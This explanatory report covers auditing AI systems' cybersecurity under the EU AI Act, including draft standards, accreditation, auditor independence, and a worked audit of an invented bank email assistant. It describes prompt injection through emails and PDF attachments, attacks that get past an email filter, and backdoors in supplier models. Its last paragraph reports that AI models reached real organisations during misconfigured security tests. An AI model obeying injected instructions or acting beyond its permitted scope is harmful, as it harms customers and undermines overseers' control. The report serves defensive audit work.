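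The draft uses the same sequence of headings under each of the five threats: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. CEN-CENELEC define detection as identifying an attack or an attempted attack, and control as limiting or managing the consequences over time. Suppose a company runs a spam filter that keeps learning from new mail. To prevent poisoning, it might restrict which emails can enter the training data. It might detect an attack from a sudden rise in missed spam, respond by pausing the learning, and resolve the problem by removing the suspect emails and retraining. As a control, it might cap how far any one day's mail can change the filter. The sequence is useful to an auditor because a company that screens its training data very well may still have no plan for when the screening fails.

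Clause 11 is about verification and testing, with separate headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and "composite and red-team testing". Three other headings match questions an auditor had to ask about the laboratory's 2% result in the previous section. "Life cycle triggers" concerns when to test, "attacker knowledge assumptions" is part of the threat model, and "acceptance criteria" concerns what counts as a pass. EN 304 223 has no provision devoted to attacker knowledge assumptions or acceptance criteria.

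An auditor cannot tell from the headings how strict the requirements are. The section titled "Acceptance criteria" could set a maximum attack success rate or require the provider to choose one. The opening pages give some support to both readings. CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. They also let a provider substitute another measure when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

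Only the contents list and opening pages of *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) are free to read, so outsiders cannot easily check what it requires. DIN, Germany's standards body, sells the full text from €149.80. That price is small for a bank but could deter a journalist or a customer who wants to know what a company's claim of conformity means.

### When will it be ready?

Comments on the German edition closed on 15 July 2026. A June 2026 record in a standards catalogue lists the CEN-CENELEC draft as "Not Harmonized" and gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. Publication alone would not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must also cite the standard.

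If prEN 18282 moves at the same pace as EN 18286, it would reach the Official Journal around June 2027. The enquiry on the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), opened on 30 October 2025, and the Commission had cited the finished standard by the start of December 2026, about 13 months later. This is a rough estimate based on one case, and a cybersecurity standard may attract more objections than one on quality management.

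The European Commission has proposed cutting the average time to write a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian news report. The proposal would also let companies use some interim results to show conformity before a standard is final, and set rules on access to standards that support EU law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider it.

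Until the harmonised standards are available, companies can use interim guidance such as the conformity assessment guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, which AESIA says is not legally binding. A company can also hire an auditor to check its system against the current draft of prEN 18282. The audit report should then identify the document as a draft and give its date, and neither the company nor the auditor should suggest that a good result brings any legal benefit.

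### Evidence that AI standards are vague

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* attempts to measure how well AI frameworks serve as security guidance. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three frameworks line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security. Agreement between the researchers was high, from 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four industry experts then reviewed a sample weighted towards the most serious concerns, and the researchers kept a reviewed concern only if at least three of the four accepted it.

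*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The researchers attributed 60 of them to processes that the documents did not fully define and 33 to ambiguous wording, together about two-thirds of the total. For example, they objected to the phrase "acceptable limits" in the NIST framework because it did not define what was acceptable.

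The study's percentages are less reliable than the list. It reports that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but elsewhere gives 56.41%, and its counts of high and extremely high risks, 49 out of 78, give 63%. The measure's name, "Compliance-Security Gap Percentage", is also misleading, because the formula divides the number of serious concerns by the number of all concerns the researchers found. If they had found 49 serious concerns and no minor ones, the "gap" would have been 100%, even though the framework would have had fewer problems. The measure therefore cannot show what share of real risks a framework leaves open, and it is a poor basis for ranking frameworks.

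The three frameworks are also guidance, and the researchers acknowledge that none was written as a standard against adversarial attacks. Their findings are a good reason to add detail before using such guidance as security criteria. The study did not examine EN 304 223 or prEN 18282, so its findings are not evidence about either.

The ICO toolkit advised companies to consult their data protection officer about the legal basis for processing data. The study's researchers first considered this recommendation unenforceable, but the experts pointed out that a company could document the consultation, which would give an auditor something to check. Documentation can often make vague advice about a process auditable, but it would not fix a requirement to "withstand" attacks, because the auditor would still not know how much resistance is enough.

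In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can assess robustness under the AI Act without stating which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Their argument is conceptual, and they support it by comparing two published studies of medical image classifiers.

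The two medical systems both use neural networks to find signs of disease in images, but their researchers tested them for different risks. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its researchers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on images from the United States as well, to see how it handled a change of population. A standard that required only one of these tests would have left the other system's main risk untested.

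Tamponi and colleagues conclude that standards written for every kind of AI system may be too general to guide anyone. They note that the Commission requested concrete, verifiable specifications and, where relevant, provisions for particular fields, and in their view the existing and planned robustness standards did not appear to meet that request. They wrote before prEN 18282 went out for comment, and about robustness in general rather than cybersecurity under Article 15(5), so their criticism is worth checking against that draft but is not a finding about it.

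### Should a standard fix the threshold?

A fixed threshold would make certificates easier to compare. If one laboratory sets itself a limit of 1% for successful attacks and another sets 10%, both can pass an audit, and a customer who sees only the certificates would not know that one assistant had to meet a much stricter limit. A common limit would also stop companies from choosing a number they were sure to meet, and would make two auditors with the same evidence more likely to reach the same conclusion. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* favours this direction and calls for specific, enforceable controls, but it does not propose a maximum success rate for attacks.

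The same attack success rate can mean very different amounts of harm. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 10,000 malicious emails a year and follows the instructions in 1% of them. Those 100 successful attacks may produce 100 misleading summaries if the assistant can only write summaries, or 100 thefts if it can transfer money. A 1% limit would be far too lenient for an assistant that can transfer money, but a limit strict enough for that assistant might keep the one that only writes summaries off the market for little benefit. Tamponi and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a higher risk calls for a lower tolerance.

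Their own comparison leaves more room for common criteria than they suggest, because it shows that tests have to differ but not that every threshold does. The researchers in both medical studies measured the AUROC, a score for how well a classifier separates sick from healthy cases, before and after the change they were testing. A standard could therefore require every provider of such a classifier to report the fall in that score, and perhaps set a maximum fall, while letting the attack or population vary with the context.

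A numerical limit also needs a fixed test. A crash-test laboratory can drive every car into the same barrier at the same speed, but attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. If a standard fixed a list of attack prompts, developers could pass by training their models to refuse those prompts, and an attacker could still succeed with new wording. If the standard let the tester choose the attacks, a 1% limit on successful attacks would be easy to meet with a weak tester and hard to meet with a strong one. In either case, customers could not assume that two models that met the same limit were equally secure.

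Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would set shared terms and principles, and standards for each field would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. The standards organisations would also keep an up-to-date repository of recommended methods, benchmarks and providers' experience, which would help with attacks that change faster than standards do. But providers would still choose among the methods, and those with the most to gain from an easy test would help propose new methods, so somebody independent would have to decide which methods are good enough.

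The stronger case is for a general standard that fixes the parts of the criterion that do not depend on the field. It could require every provider to state the attacker's knowledge and resources, define what counts as one attempt, explain how it counts successes, and record the threshold before the test begins. The threshold itself could come from a standard for the field, a regulator or the customer, rather than from the provider, which has more reason to make it lenient. Banks, for example, might agree on one threshold for assistants that can move money and another for those that cannot.

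If the only applicable requirement is as open-ended as provision 5.1.2-2, the auditor may have to use the company's own threshold and should state in the report that the number came from the company. Without a threshold, the auditor can report the measured rate and the test conditions, but should not conclude from them that the system "withstands" attack.

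## Who performs these audits, and what makes them competent and independent?

Suppose an auditor reports that the bank's email assistant meets an agreed limit of 1% on successful prompt injections. How much a customer should rely on the report depends on whether the auditor was skilled enough to attack the assistant properly and could have reported a failure without losing business.

### The assessors

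An internal audit team works for the company it audits, so it can read the code, see the failed tests and talk to engineers, who may be more open with a colleague than with a stranger. Managers can act on the team's findings before an attacker finds the same problems. The findings are much less useful to outsiders, who may never see the full report and cannot tell whether a manager softened it.

A customer that audits its supplier has a strong reason to look for problems, since it will bear some of the harm if the product fails. But it can see only what the contract allows, and it will concentrate on its own risks. A hospital that uses the same model as a bank cannot assume that the bank's audit of the supplier covered leaks of patient records.

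An outsider can check a certificate's scope, the version of the standard it covers, and whether the certification body has withdrawn it. This makes the certificate easy to use, but people can easily misread it if its scope covers only a management system.

A testing laboratory produces measurements, such as how many of 2,000 attacks succeed, that other assessors can use. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has announced that it will work with QuantPi, whose platform tests AI systems without access to their parameters or training data. QuantPi's chief executive says that a notified body for machinery has formally recognised the company's evidence. The platform gives statistical guarantees about a system's behaviour, which are useful for ordinary variation, such as changing light in a factory, but less useful against an attacker who searches for an input that makes the system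 fail. TÜV SÜD describes QuantPi's quality system as "aligned" with the ISO standard for laboratories. A company can align itself with a standard without an outside check, so a customer should ask whether anyone outside QuantPi has confirmed the alignment.

A notified body is an independent organization that an EU country has designated to carry out assessments under EU law. Its conclusion has legal force because a provider cannot sell some products in the EU without its certificate. That conclusion covers only the legal requirements that the body assessed.

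Specialist security firms are often the most skilled at attacking models. Most have no accreditation specific to testing AI systems against attack, and the client usually sets the scope and decides whether to publish the report. Successful attacks are strong evidence that a system is weak, but if the firm finds none, an outsider needs to know who tested the system, for how long and with what access.

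Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models. They do not depend on developers' fees, and they can draw on what security agencies know about attackers. But developers mostly give them access voluntarily, so an institute that publishes harsh findings might lose it. The institutes usually report what a model did in their tests rather than certify that it meets a standard.

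### How the chain of trust works

Few customers can judge an assessor's skill for themselves. Accreditation is meant to help by having an authorised body formally recognise that an assessor is competent for a defined task. In the EU, the chain has five steps:

1. Each country appoints one national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. Germany's is DAkkS, and the Netherlands has the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA).
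2. The accreditation body has to meet a standard of its own, ISO/IEC 17011. Other countries' accreditation bodies review it through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), according to *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*, an article in a German online magazine.
3. An assessor applies for accreditation for particular tasks. The accreditation body checks its competence and impartiality against the ISO standard for those tasks.
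4. If the assessor wants to carry out third-party assessments required by EU law, a national authority must also designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states. The assessor is then a notified body.
5. The assessor examines the developer or its product, and issues or refuses a certificate.

An assessor can be accredited without being a notified body. On 18 March 2026, DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric AI systems under the AI Act. Six days later, BSI (2026), the British Standards Institution, announced a temporary accreditation for biometric systems. The Dutch Accreditation Council (RvA) granted both. A provider that needs a notified body should check the Commission's public list of them before hiring either company.

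The scope of an accreditation also matters. DEKRA's accreditation covers systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them by physical traits or behaviour. It is not evidence that DEKRA can test a bank's assistant for prompt injection, though DEKRA may well be able to.

Organizations higher in the accreditation chain mostly check how those below them work. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, could find a certifier's procedures and staff records in order even if the certifier had accepted a test that used 400 weak attack emails. Accreditation bodies watch some assessments in person, but an observer who knows little about adversarial machine learning may not notice that the attacks were weak.

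### Certifying a management system or a product

The four standards that matter most for the third step apply to assessors rather than developers, so a developer that advertises itself as "certified to ISO/IEC 42006" either has misunderstood the standard or hopes to mislead its customers.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that audit and certify management systems | How an organisation works |
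| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A sample, product or system under test |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, services and processes | Whether the product, service or process meets its requirements |

ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) lists the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 beside ISO/IEC 27006-1, which does the same for information security. ISO and IEC published the final standard in 2025.

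A certifier could certify the bank's management system even though 3% of the malicious emails worked, as long as the bank had handled that result as its own processes require. To certify the assistant as a product, the certifier would have to establish whether a named version met the 1% limit. A product certificate would give a customer more information about the assistant as tested, but little about the next version or how the bank would respond to a newly published attack.

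CEN-CENELEC report that under the EU's former medical device directives, notified bodies expected makers of software devices to run a full quality assurance system, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The same reasoning applies to adversarial attacks, where testers cannot try every input an attacker might choose. Auditors therefore have good reason to examine the organisation in addition to examining the product.

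Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess technical systems. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) therefore prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own notified-body procedure, which covers technical documentation as well as the quality management system. Where EA prefers 17021-1 under other product laws, it also requires auditors to know enough about the product "to make professional judgments related to product requirements".

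DAkkS makes a similar distinction under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Assessors need accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065 to examine a type of product, and to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for the procedure based on a manufacturer's quality assurance. A buyer who sees an accreditation mark should therefore check which standard it refers to.

### Which systems need a notified body?

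Many AI systems are not legally required to undergo an audit. Article 43 of the AI Act specifies who carries out the conformity assessment for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council amended the article in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under either of two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometrics, education and employment. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of such a product.

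| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, with harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, with those standards missing or not fully applied | A notified body |
| Other Annex III uses, such as education or employment | The provider |
| Product under Annex I, Section A, such as a lift, toy or medical device | Whoever the product's own law requires, with added checks from the AI Act |
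| Product under Annex I, Section B, such as a vehicle | Outside Article 43; the product's own law governs |

A system that falls under both Annex III and Section A of Annex I follows the assessment route for the product. If a biometric system needs the notified-body procedure and police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use it, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

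In a self-assessment, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. No outsider has to review the system before it goes on sale. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore be the only judge of whether an applicant can fool the software with hidden text. AESIA (2025) reproduces a clause that lets the Commission extend the notified-body route to these other uses. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

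Suppose a company sells a system that scans faces at a stadium to find banned fans. The Commission has not yet cited a harmonised standard for the Act's cybersecurity requirement, so the company cannot apply one. It will need a notified body once the high-risk rules apply, unless the Commission issues common specifications instead. The notified body examines the company's quality system and technical documentation. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

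Product manufacturers can sometimes avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the amended Article 43 allows this only when the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A toy manufacturer, for example, could follow every toy safety standard and still need an outside assessor because the AI standards are not ready.

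The amendment also repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act that could change who assesses security in practice. A high-risk AI system that meets that act's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements but, according to a recital, only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. An auditor who receives such a declaration should check that it covers poisoning and evasion as well as passwords and software updates.

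### Is there anyone to do the assessments?

The notified-body route depends on national authorities being ready to designate assessors. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule one week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late appointing the authorities that designate assessors of AI medical devices.

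Parliament and the Council acknowledged the delays and made a temporary exception for existing notified bodies. A body that already assesses products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them before it is designated under the AI Act, provided authorities have already checked that it meets the Act's rules on independence, professional competence and staff with knowledge of AI. It must apply for designation within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force, by late January 2028. This should reduce queues, but a body with long experience of assessing insulin pumps may have little experience of attacks designed to deceive their software.

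### Weaknesses in the legal routes

Jacobs and colleagues work for DAkkS, though they write in their own names. They mapped which assessment procedures apply to each kind of product under the AI Act. They think AI assessors have to examine the organisation as well as the system, and keep checking the system once it is in use. A one-time inspection is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to predict.

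Under the original Article 43, an assessor could examine the design and AI documentation of some products without auditing the provider's quality management system. The Commission proposed to require that audit, but its proposal also deleted the sentence that required checks of the AI documentation and, where needed, tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that an assessor could then approve an organisation without examining its AI system.

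The law that Parliament and the Council adopted does not have this defect, though the warning was fair to the proposal. The law requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the documentation checks and testing rules, and adds continued surveillance of that system.

Their criticism of self-assessment still applies. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own quality system once, and no outside body monitors it afterwards. A provider could check its defences properly before release and then neglect them as attackers learn new methods.

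The Act's test for high-risk products also has a gap. An AI system in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment, and the July amendment kept this condition. Legislators often set the risk classes in older product laws without AI in mind, so adding a model that an attacker can fool may not move the product into a stricter class.

Custom-made medical devices are the worst case Jacobs and colleagues found. Software made to order for one patient could support decisions that might cause death, and medical device law would place it in the highest risk class. But that law does not require third-party assessment unless the device is an implant, so the AI Act does not treat the software as high-risk. The Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements then do not apply, and not even self-assessment is required. Jacobs and colleagues think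 the legislator probably did not intend this.

They are more positive about the assessors, and conclude that the preferred accreditation standards generally suit the AI Act. They compared what each standard covers with what each procedure requires, but did not test whether accredited bodies notice a poisoned dataset or a weak defence. Their employer accredits assessors, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

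### Who has the skills?

Auditors know how to sample records, interview staff and word findings so that the evidence supports them, while specialists in adversarial machine learning know how to adapt an attack to a defence and recognise a test that was too easy. Few people have trained in both, and many of the practitioners whom Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed were new to auditing robustness. An auditor might accept the bank's log of 400 attempts because every entry is complete, without noticing, as a specialist would, that all 400 emails used the same trick. A specialist who breaks the assistant with an attack outside the agreed threat model might wrongly report a nonconformity.

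Lack of skill matters most when the assessor has to decide whether the provider's tests are good enough. A notified body that employs nobody who can attack a model may accept inadequate tests, and so never have to run its own.

The usual solution is a team led by an experienced auditor, with a technical expert who designs or reviews the attacks. An assessor can also hire a security firm. But the lead auditor, who signs the conclusion, may be unable to tell whether an expert is competent or just confident. The AI Act therefore requires notified bodies to have enough in-house competence to evaluate work that outsiders do for them.

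Accreditation bodies could also test skill directly through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results. The sample could be a model with a planted backdoor, to see which laboratories find it. Laboratories would eventually learn what to expect, so the organiser would need new models and new attacks each time. Even then, a good score would show skill only against attacks the organiser had thought of.

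### Can an auditor be independent if the developer pays?

In most third-party audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies hired this way. An auditor who wants to keep a client may be able to satisfy it without lying, by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the client's own attack set, or interpreting "withstand adversarial AI attacks" generously.

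A firm that audits a client it has advised has another reason to be lenient, because a harsh audit could expose its own bad advice. DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* offers companies certification under ISO/IEC 42001 or a readiness assessment. DEKRA's *EU AI Act* page advertises support "from training to formal conformity assessment" for biometric systems. Neither page shows that DEKRA has broken a rule or judged its own advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems but allows general training. A readiness assessment that only lists gaps resembles an early audit, but it becomes consultancy if the assessor also advises the client specifically on how to fill them.

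Stricter separation of services would bar a firm from auditing any company that it, or another firm in its group, had recently advised. The main objection is that skilled people are scarce. If only ten firms in a country can attack language models well and a developer has already hired six of them as advisers, only four are left to audit it. A compromise is to apply the bar for a fixed period, such as two years, and to individuals as well as firms, so that a specialist cannot avoid it by changing employer.

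Rotation would make developers change auditors every few years. This would limit the future income an auditor could lose by reporting a failure, and a new auditor may question something the old one had stopped noticing. EU law already requires rotation for the financial auditors of listed companies, generally after ten years. But a new auditor has to learn the system from scratch, and may miss a weakness that someone with three years' experience of it would have found. Rotation also leaves the developer free to pick a lenient successor. Changing the lead auditor but keeping the firm would preserve more knowledge, though the firm would still want to keep the client.

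A public register could list each audit with the auditor, the system and version, the criteria, the date and the result, including refused and withdrawn certificates. Customers could then see whether a developer had dismissed an auditor shortly after a bad result, or whether an auditor had never failed anyone. Developers may object that publishing unrepaired weaknesses helps attackers, which justifies delaying or omitting technical details but not hiding that an audit took place. A stronger objection is that a register can make a shallow audit look official, because readers see a pass without knowing how thorough the testing was. The register would therefore need to include the threat model and the amount of testing.

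Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer deals with the conflict more directly. The July amendment does this for a limited group of systems, mainly those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose AI model and those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the Commission appoints a notified body to carry it out on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it badly.

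The provider still pays the notified body directly. This matters less when the provider cannot reward a lenient assessor with the next contract, although the assessor may still hope to sell it other services. The arrangement depends on the Commission having staff who can recognise a poor assessment. A regulator that picks the assessor may also be reluctant to admit that it picked badly. The arrangement covers few systems so far, and most developers of high-risk AI will choose their own assessor or assess themselves.

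## What does the auditor do, from scope to report?

The work follows much the same order whoever chooses the auditor. ISO's auditing guidelines, revised in May 2026, explain how to run an audit programme and carry out each audit. ISO wrote them for management systems but allows auditors to use them for other kinds of audit. They are not specific to AI, and ETSI's guide to its AI security requirements does not cover how to verify those requirements.

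The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) specify whom auditors should interview, which records they should sample and what they should check in them when auditing companies that develop and train models. The guidelines are written for the AI Controls Matrix, so an auditor working to EN 304 223 can use their procedures but not their criteria.

In an invented example, a bank hires an outside auditor to judge its customer-service assistant against EN 304 223. The assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds of up to €100 by itself. Larger refunds, up to €2,000, need an employee's approval. Two online retailers can also query the assistant through an API. The bank bought the model's files from a supplier and fine-tuned the model on old customer emails and a public collection of complaint letters. A hosting company runs the fine-tuned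 model. Under EN 304 223, the bank is both a developer and a system operator.

### Scope, criteria and version

The auditor and the bank first agree in writing what the audit will cover. Kemp's *Security audits on artificial intelligence systems* identifies data sources, models and application interfaces as areas to examine. For this bank, that means the fine-tuning data, the adapted model, the mailbox, the API and the connection to the payment system. The supplier refuses to show how it trained the original model, so the audit excludes that training. The auditor should record the refusal, because a backdoor in the supplier's model could affect every refund.

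They also agree on the criteria. The auditor will report nonconformities only against the "shall" provisions and will list departures from the "should" provisions separately. ETSI sets no limit on successful attacks, so the bank's board sets one before testing starts. At most 1% of malicious emails may produce an unauthorised refund. The threat model describes an outsider who has a customer account and can email the bank but has no inside knowledge of the assistant.

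Next the auditor defines the version to be tested. Two copies of the same model can behave differently if one has a different system prompt, a stricter email filter or permission to pay larger refunds, so the auditor records the prompt, filter and refund limit, together with a hash of the model file, as "version 3.2". The technical tests will apply only to that version. Checks on whether staff followed procedures need to cover a period instead, and here the parties choose 1 March to 31 August.

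### The threat model and the inventory

Under provision 5.2.1-1, the bank must keep an inventory of its assets and the connections between them. The auditor compares it with the threat model to look for anything that appears in only one of them. The inventory shows that the assistant reads PDF attachments, but the threat model mentions only email text. An attacker could hide instructions in an attachment, and ETSI's guide uses PDF uploads as an example of this risk. The auditor makes a note to check whether the bank tested attachments.

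The guide also suggests listing every system the assistant can use, with its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm the assistant could do with them. The specialist should consider what happens if the assistant uses those systems in the wrong order, such as paying a refund before checking whether the customer had bought anything.

The auditor should question the bank's risk ratings too. In one of ETSI's examples, a company rates indirect prompt injection as high risk for a recruitment chatbot but low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The bank could copy the "low" rating because its assistant also summarises text, even though the assistant can also pay out money.

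### Documents and interviews

The auditor reads documents to learn what the bank intended to do and what it claims to have done. The bank hands over its security policies, test reports, change records and the supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to check whether such outside assessments cover the environments where the provider trains and deploys its models. The supplier's certificate covers its head office but not the team that trained the model, so it is weak evidence about the model.

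Interviews can uncover work that the documents don't record. The auditor should talk to the people who run a control as well as the manager responsible for it, preferably separately. For example, the head of development might say that every change to the system prompt is reviewed and recorded in the audit trail, while an engineer on night duty mentions that she edits the prompt directly when something urgent comes up.

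Her remark is not enough for a nonconformity, but the auditor now knows where to look. The audit trail contains 44 prompt changes, while the hosting company's deployment log contains 46. An auditor who checked only a sample of the 44 might have found every record perfect. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors to confirm that a list is complete before sampling from it, for example by comparing a list of models with the logs of training runs.

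### Checking whether the controls operate

The table shows eight of the requirements and what the auditor found. All the findings are invented.

| Provision | Evidence requested | Check made | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3, audit trail | History of changes to the model, datasets and prompts | Compare it with the hosting company's deployment log | Minor nonconformity: 2 of 46 prompt changes are missing |
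| 5.1.4-3, human oversight | Approval rule and refund records | Trace 60 refunds above €100 to an employee's approval | Major nonconformity: 9 of 60 had no approval |
| 5.2.2-2, API rate limits | API settings and the reason for the limit | Exceed the limit from a test account | Conformity; observation that the limit applies per account, and a retailer can open several |
| 5.2.2-5, incident plan | The plan and records of exercises | Ask staff on duty to show how they would stop refunds | Major nonconformity: the bank never tested the plan, and stopping refunds took 50 minutes |
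| 5.2.4-1.2, component hashes | Hashes the bank gave the hosting company | Recalculate them from the files on the server | Conformity: all match |
| 5.2.4-2, training-data sources | Records of the public complaint letters | Trace 40 letters to their source and check how the bank used them | Conformity |
| 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2, testing before release and deployment | Test plan and results | Check the version tested and rerun some attacks | Conformity; observation that nobody tested PDF attachments |
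| 5.4.2-1, logs | Logs of user and system actions | Trace 20 refunds back to the emails that prompted them | Conformity: all 20 traced |

The hash check applies because the bank sends model files to another company. ETSI's guide treats the requirement as not applicable to a company that uses a provider's model only through an API, since that company has no model files to pass on. In that case, the auditor should write "not applicable" and give the reason, rather than count the requirement as met.

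The guide recommends that a company selling access to a language model set an API rate limit of "X requests per minute per user", but it leaves X blank. The bank chose 60 requests a minute and could explain why. The auditor can confirm that the bank applies this limit, but cannot call it too high without evidence that it leaves attacks unmitigated.

Security and privacy requirements can conflict in the log check. To investigate an attack, the bank needs to know which email caused a refund. But the guide advises chatbot operators not to log full prompts and answers unless they anonymise them or need them for troubleshooting. The bank logs the time, the refund and an identification number for the email, and keeps the email itself in an archive that few employees can open. An investigator can use the identification number to find the email when necessary.

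Provision 5.2.2-5 requires the bank to test and maintain its incident plan as well as write it. The plan covered how to isolate malicious messages and switch to prewritten answers if the model became unreliable, as the guide suggests for chatbots. But the only person it authorised to stop refunds had left the bank in April. The employee on duty took 50 minutes to find somebody else, and an attacker could have collected refunds the whole time.

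### The approval rule that failed

The bank's written rule for larger refunds required an employee to read the customer's email and approve the payment. The bank's threat model relied on this check to limit the damage from a successful prompt injection. The manager could show the auditor the approval screen and several correctly approved refunds.

The auditor confirmed in the payment system that the bank had paid 900 refunds above €100 during the period, then chose 60 at random. Nine, all from weekends, had no approval. An engineer explained that requests had piled up when nobody was on duty, so in May the bank had added a timer that paid any refund still waiting after four hours. An attacker who sent a malicious email on a Saturday could have received €2,000 without any employee seeing it.

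Provision 5.1.4-3 requires companies that rely on human oversight as a risk control to design, verify and maintain technical measures for it. The bank had not maintained this measure. It had also added the timer without reviewing the threats, a separate nonconformity under provision 5.1.3-1.1, which requires companies to consider security risks whenever a setting changes.

The size of the sample mattered. If 15% of all 900 refunds lacked approval, an auditor who looked at only five would have had about a 44% chance of finding nothing wrong. If only nine of the 900 had lacked approval, even a random sample of 60 would have missed all nine about 54% of the time. When one failure could be very costly, the auditor may do better to have a computer compare every payment with the approval records.

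### Design, operation and effect

The auditor could have asked three different questions about the approval rule, and an audit report should keep the answers apart.

A control is well designed if it would reduce the risk when people and software carry it out as planned. The written rule passed this test, although the timer undid it. A control operates if people and software carried it out throughout the period, which they failed to do for nine refunds. Even a control that passes both tests may not stop attacks, because an employee might approve every refund by hand and still believe a convincing false story in an email.

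The bank's email filter, which scans incoming messages for hidden instructions, shows the opposite pattern to the approval rule. Its records have no gaps, which indicates that it operates. To test how well it works, the auditor's technical expert sends the assistant 500 malicious emails written for this audit. The filter blocks 310, and four of the 190 that reach the model produce a refund. The overall attack success rate is 0.8% (4/500), below the board's limit of 1%. But the rate among emails that got past the filter was about 2.1% (4/190), so an attacker who learned to avoid the filter might succeed more than 0.8% of the time.

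Much of the Cloud Security Alliance's procedure concerns design and operation. Auditors read the development policy, interview the engineers, select a sample of models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing before release. The alliance also wants regular red teaming against new attack techniques, and measurements of how well input checks work. It doesn't specify how strong the attacks should be or how many of them should fail, so an auditor could follow every step and still accept a weak test.

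### Permission and containment for live tests

Sending 500 malicious emails to a system that can pay out money could cause the harm the audit is meant to prevent. Unauthorised access to a computer system is also a crime in many countries. The auditor therefore needs written permission before the tests begin, and the bank can give it only for systems it controls. The hosting company must agree to attacks on its servers, and so must the payment company if test refunds will pass through its network. The supplier's licence may also restrict such tests.

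The permission should name the testers, the accounts and addresses they may use, the dates, and the kinds of attack they may try. It should list what is off limits, such as the retailers' own websites, and give the phone number of someone at the bank who can stop the test at any hour. A tester who finds a way into a system that the permission doesn't cover should stop and report it rather than explore the system.

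Containment limits what a test can affect if an attack works. The safest arrangement is a separate copy of version 3.2 with invented customers and a payment simulator that records refunds without sending money. The copy should use passwords that work nowhere else, and the network should block every outside connection that the test does not need. Before the first attack, the testers should try to reach an outside address from the copy and confirm that they cannot, because a network diagram is poor evidence that the network is isolated.

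This check matters because in 2026 some AI models reached real organisations during security tests that people had misconfigured. Those tests measured the models' own hacking abilities, whereas in the bank's compliance audit the assistant is the target. But the assistant can also act on other systems, and an injected instruction could direct it towards one that the testers had forgotten to disconnect.

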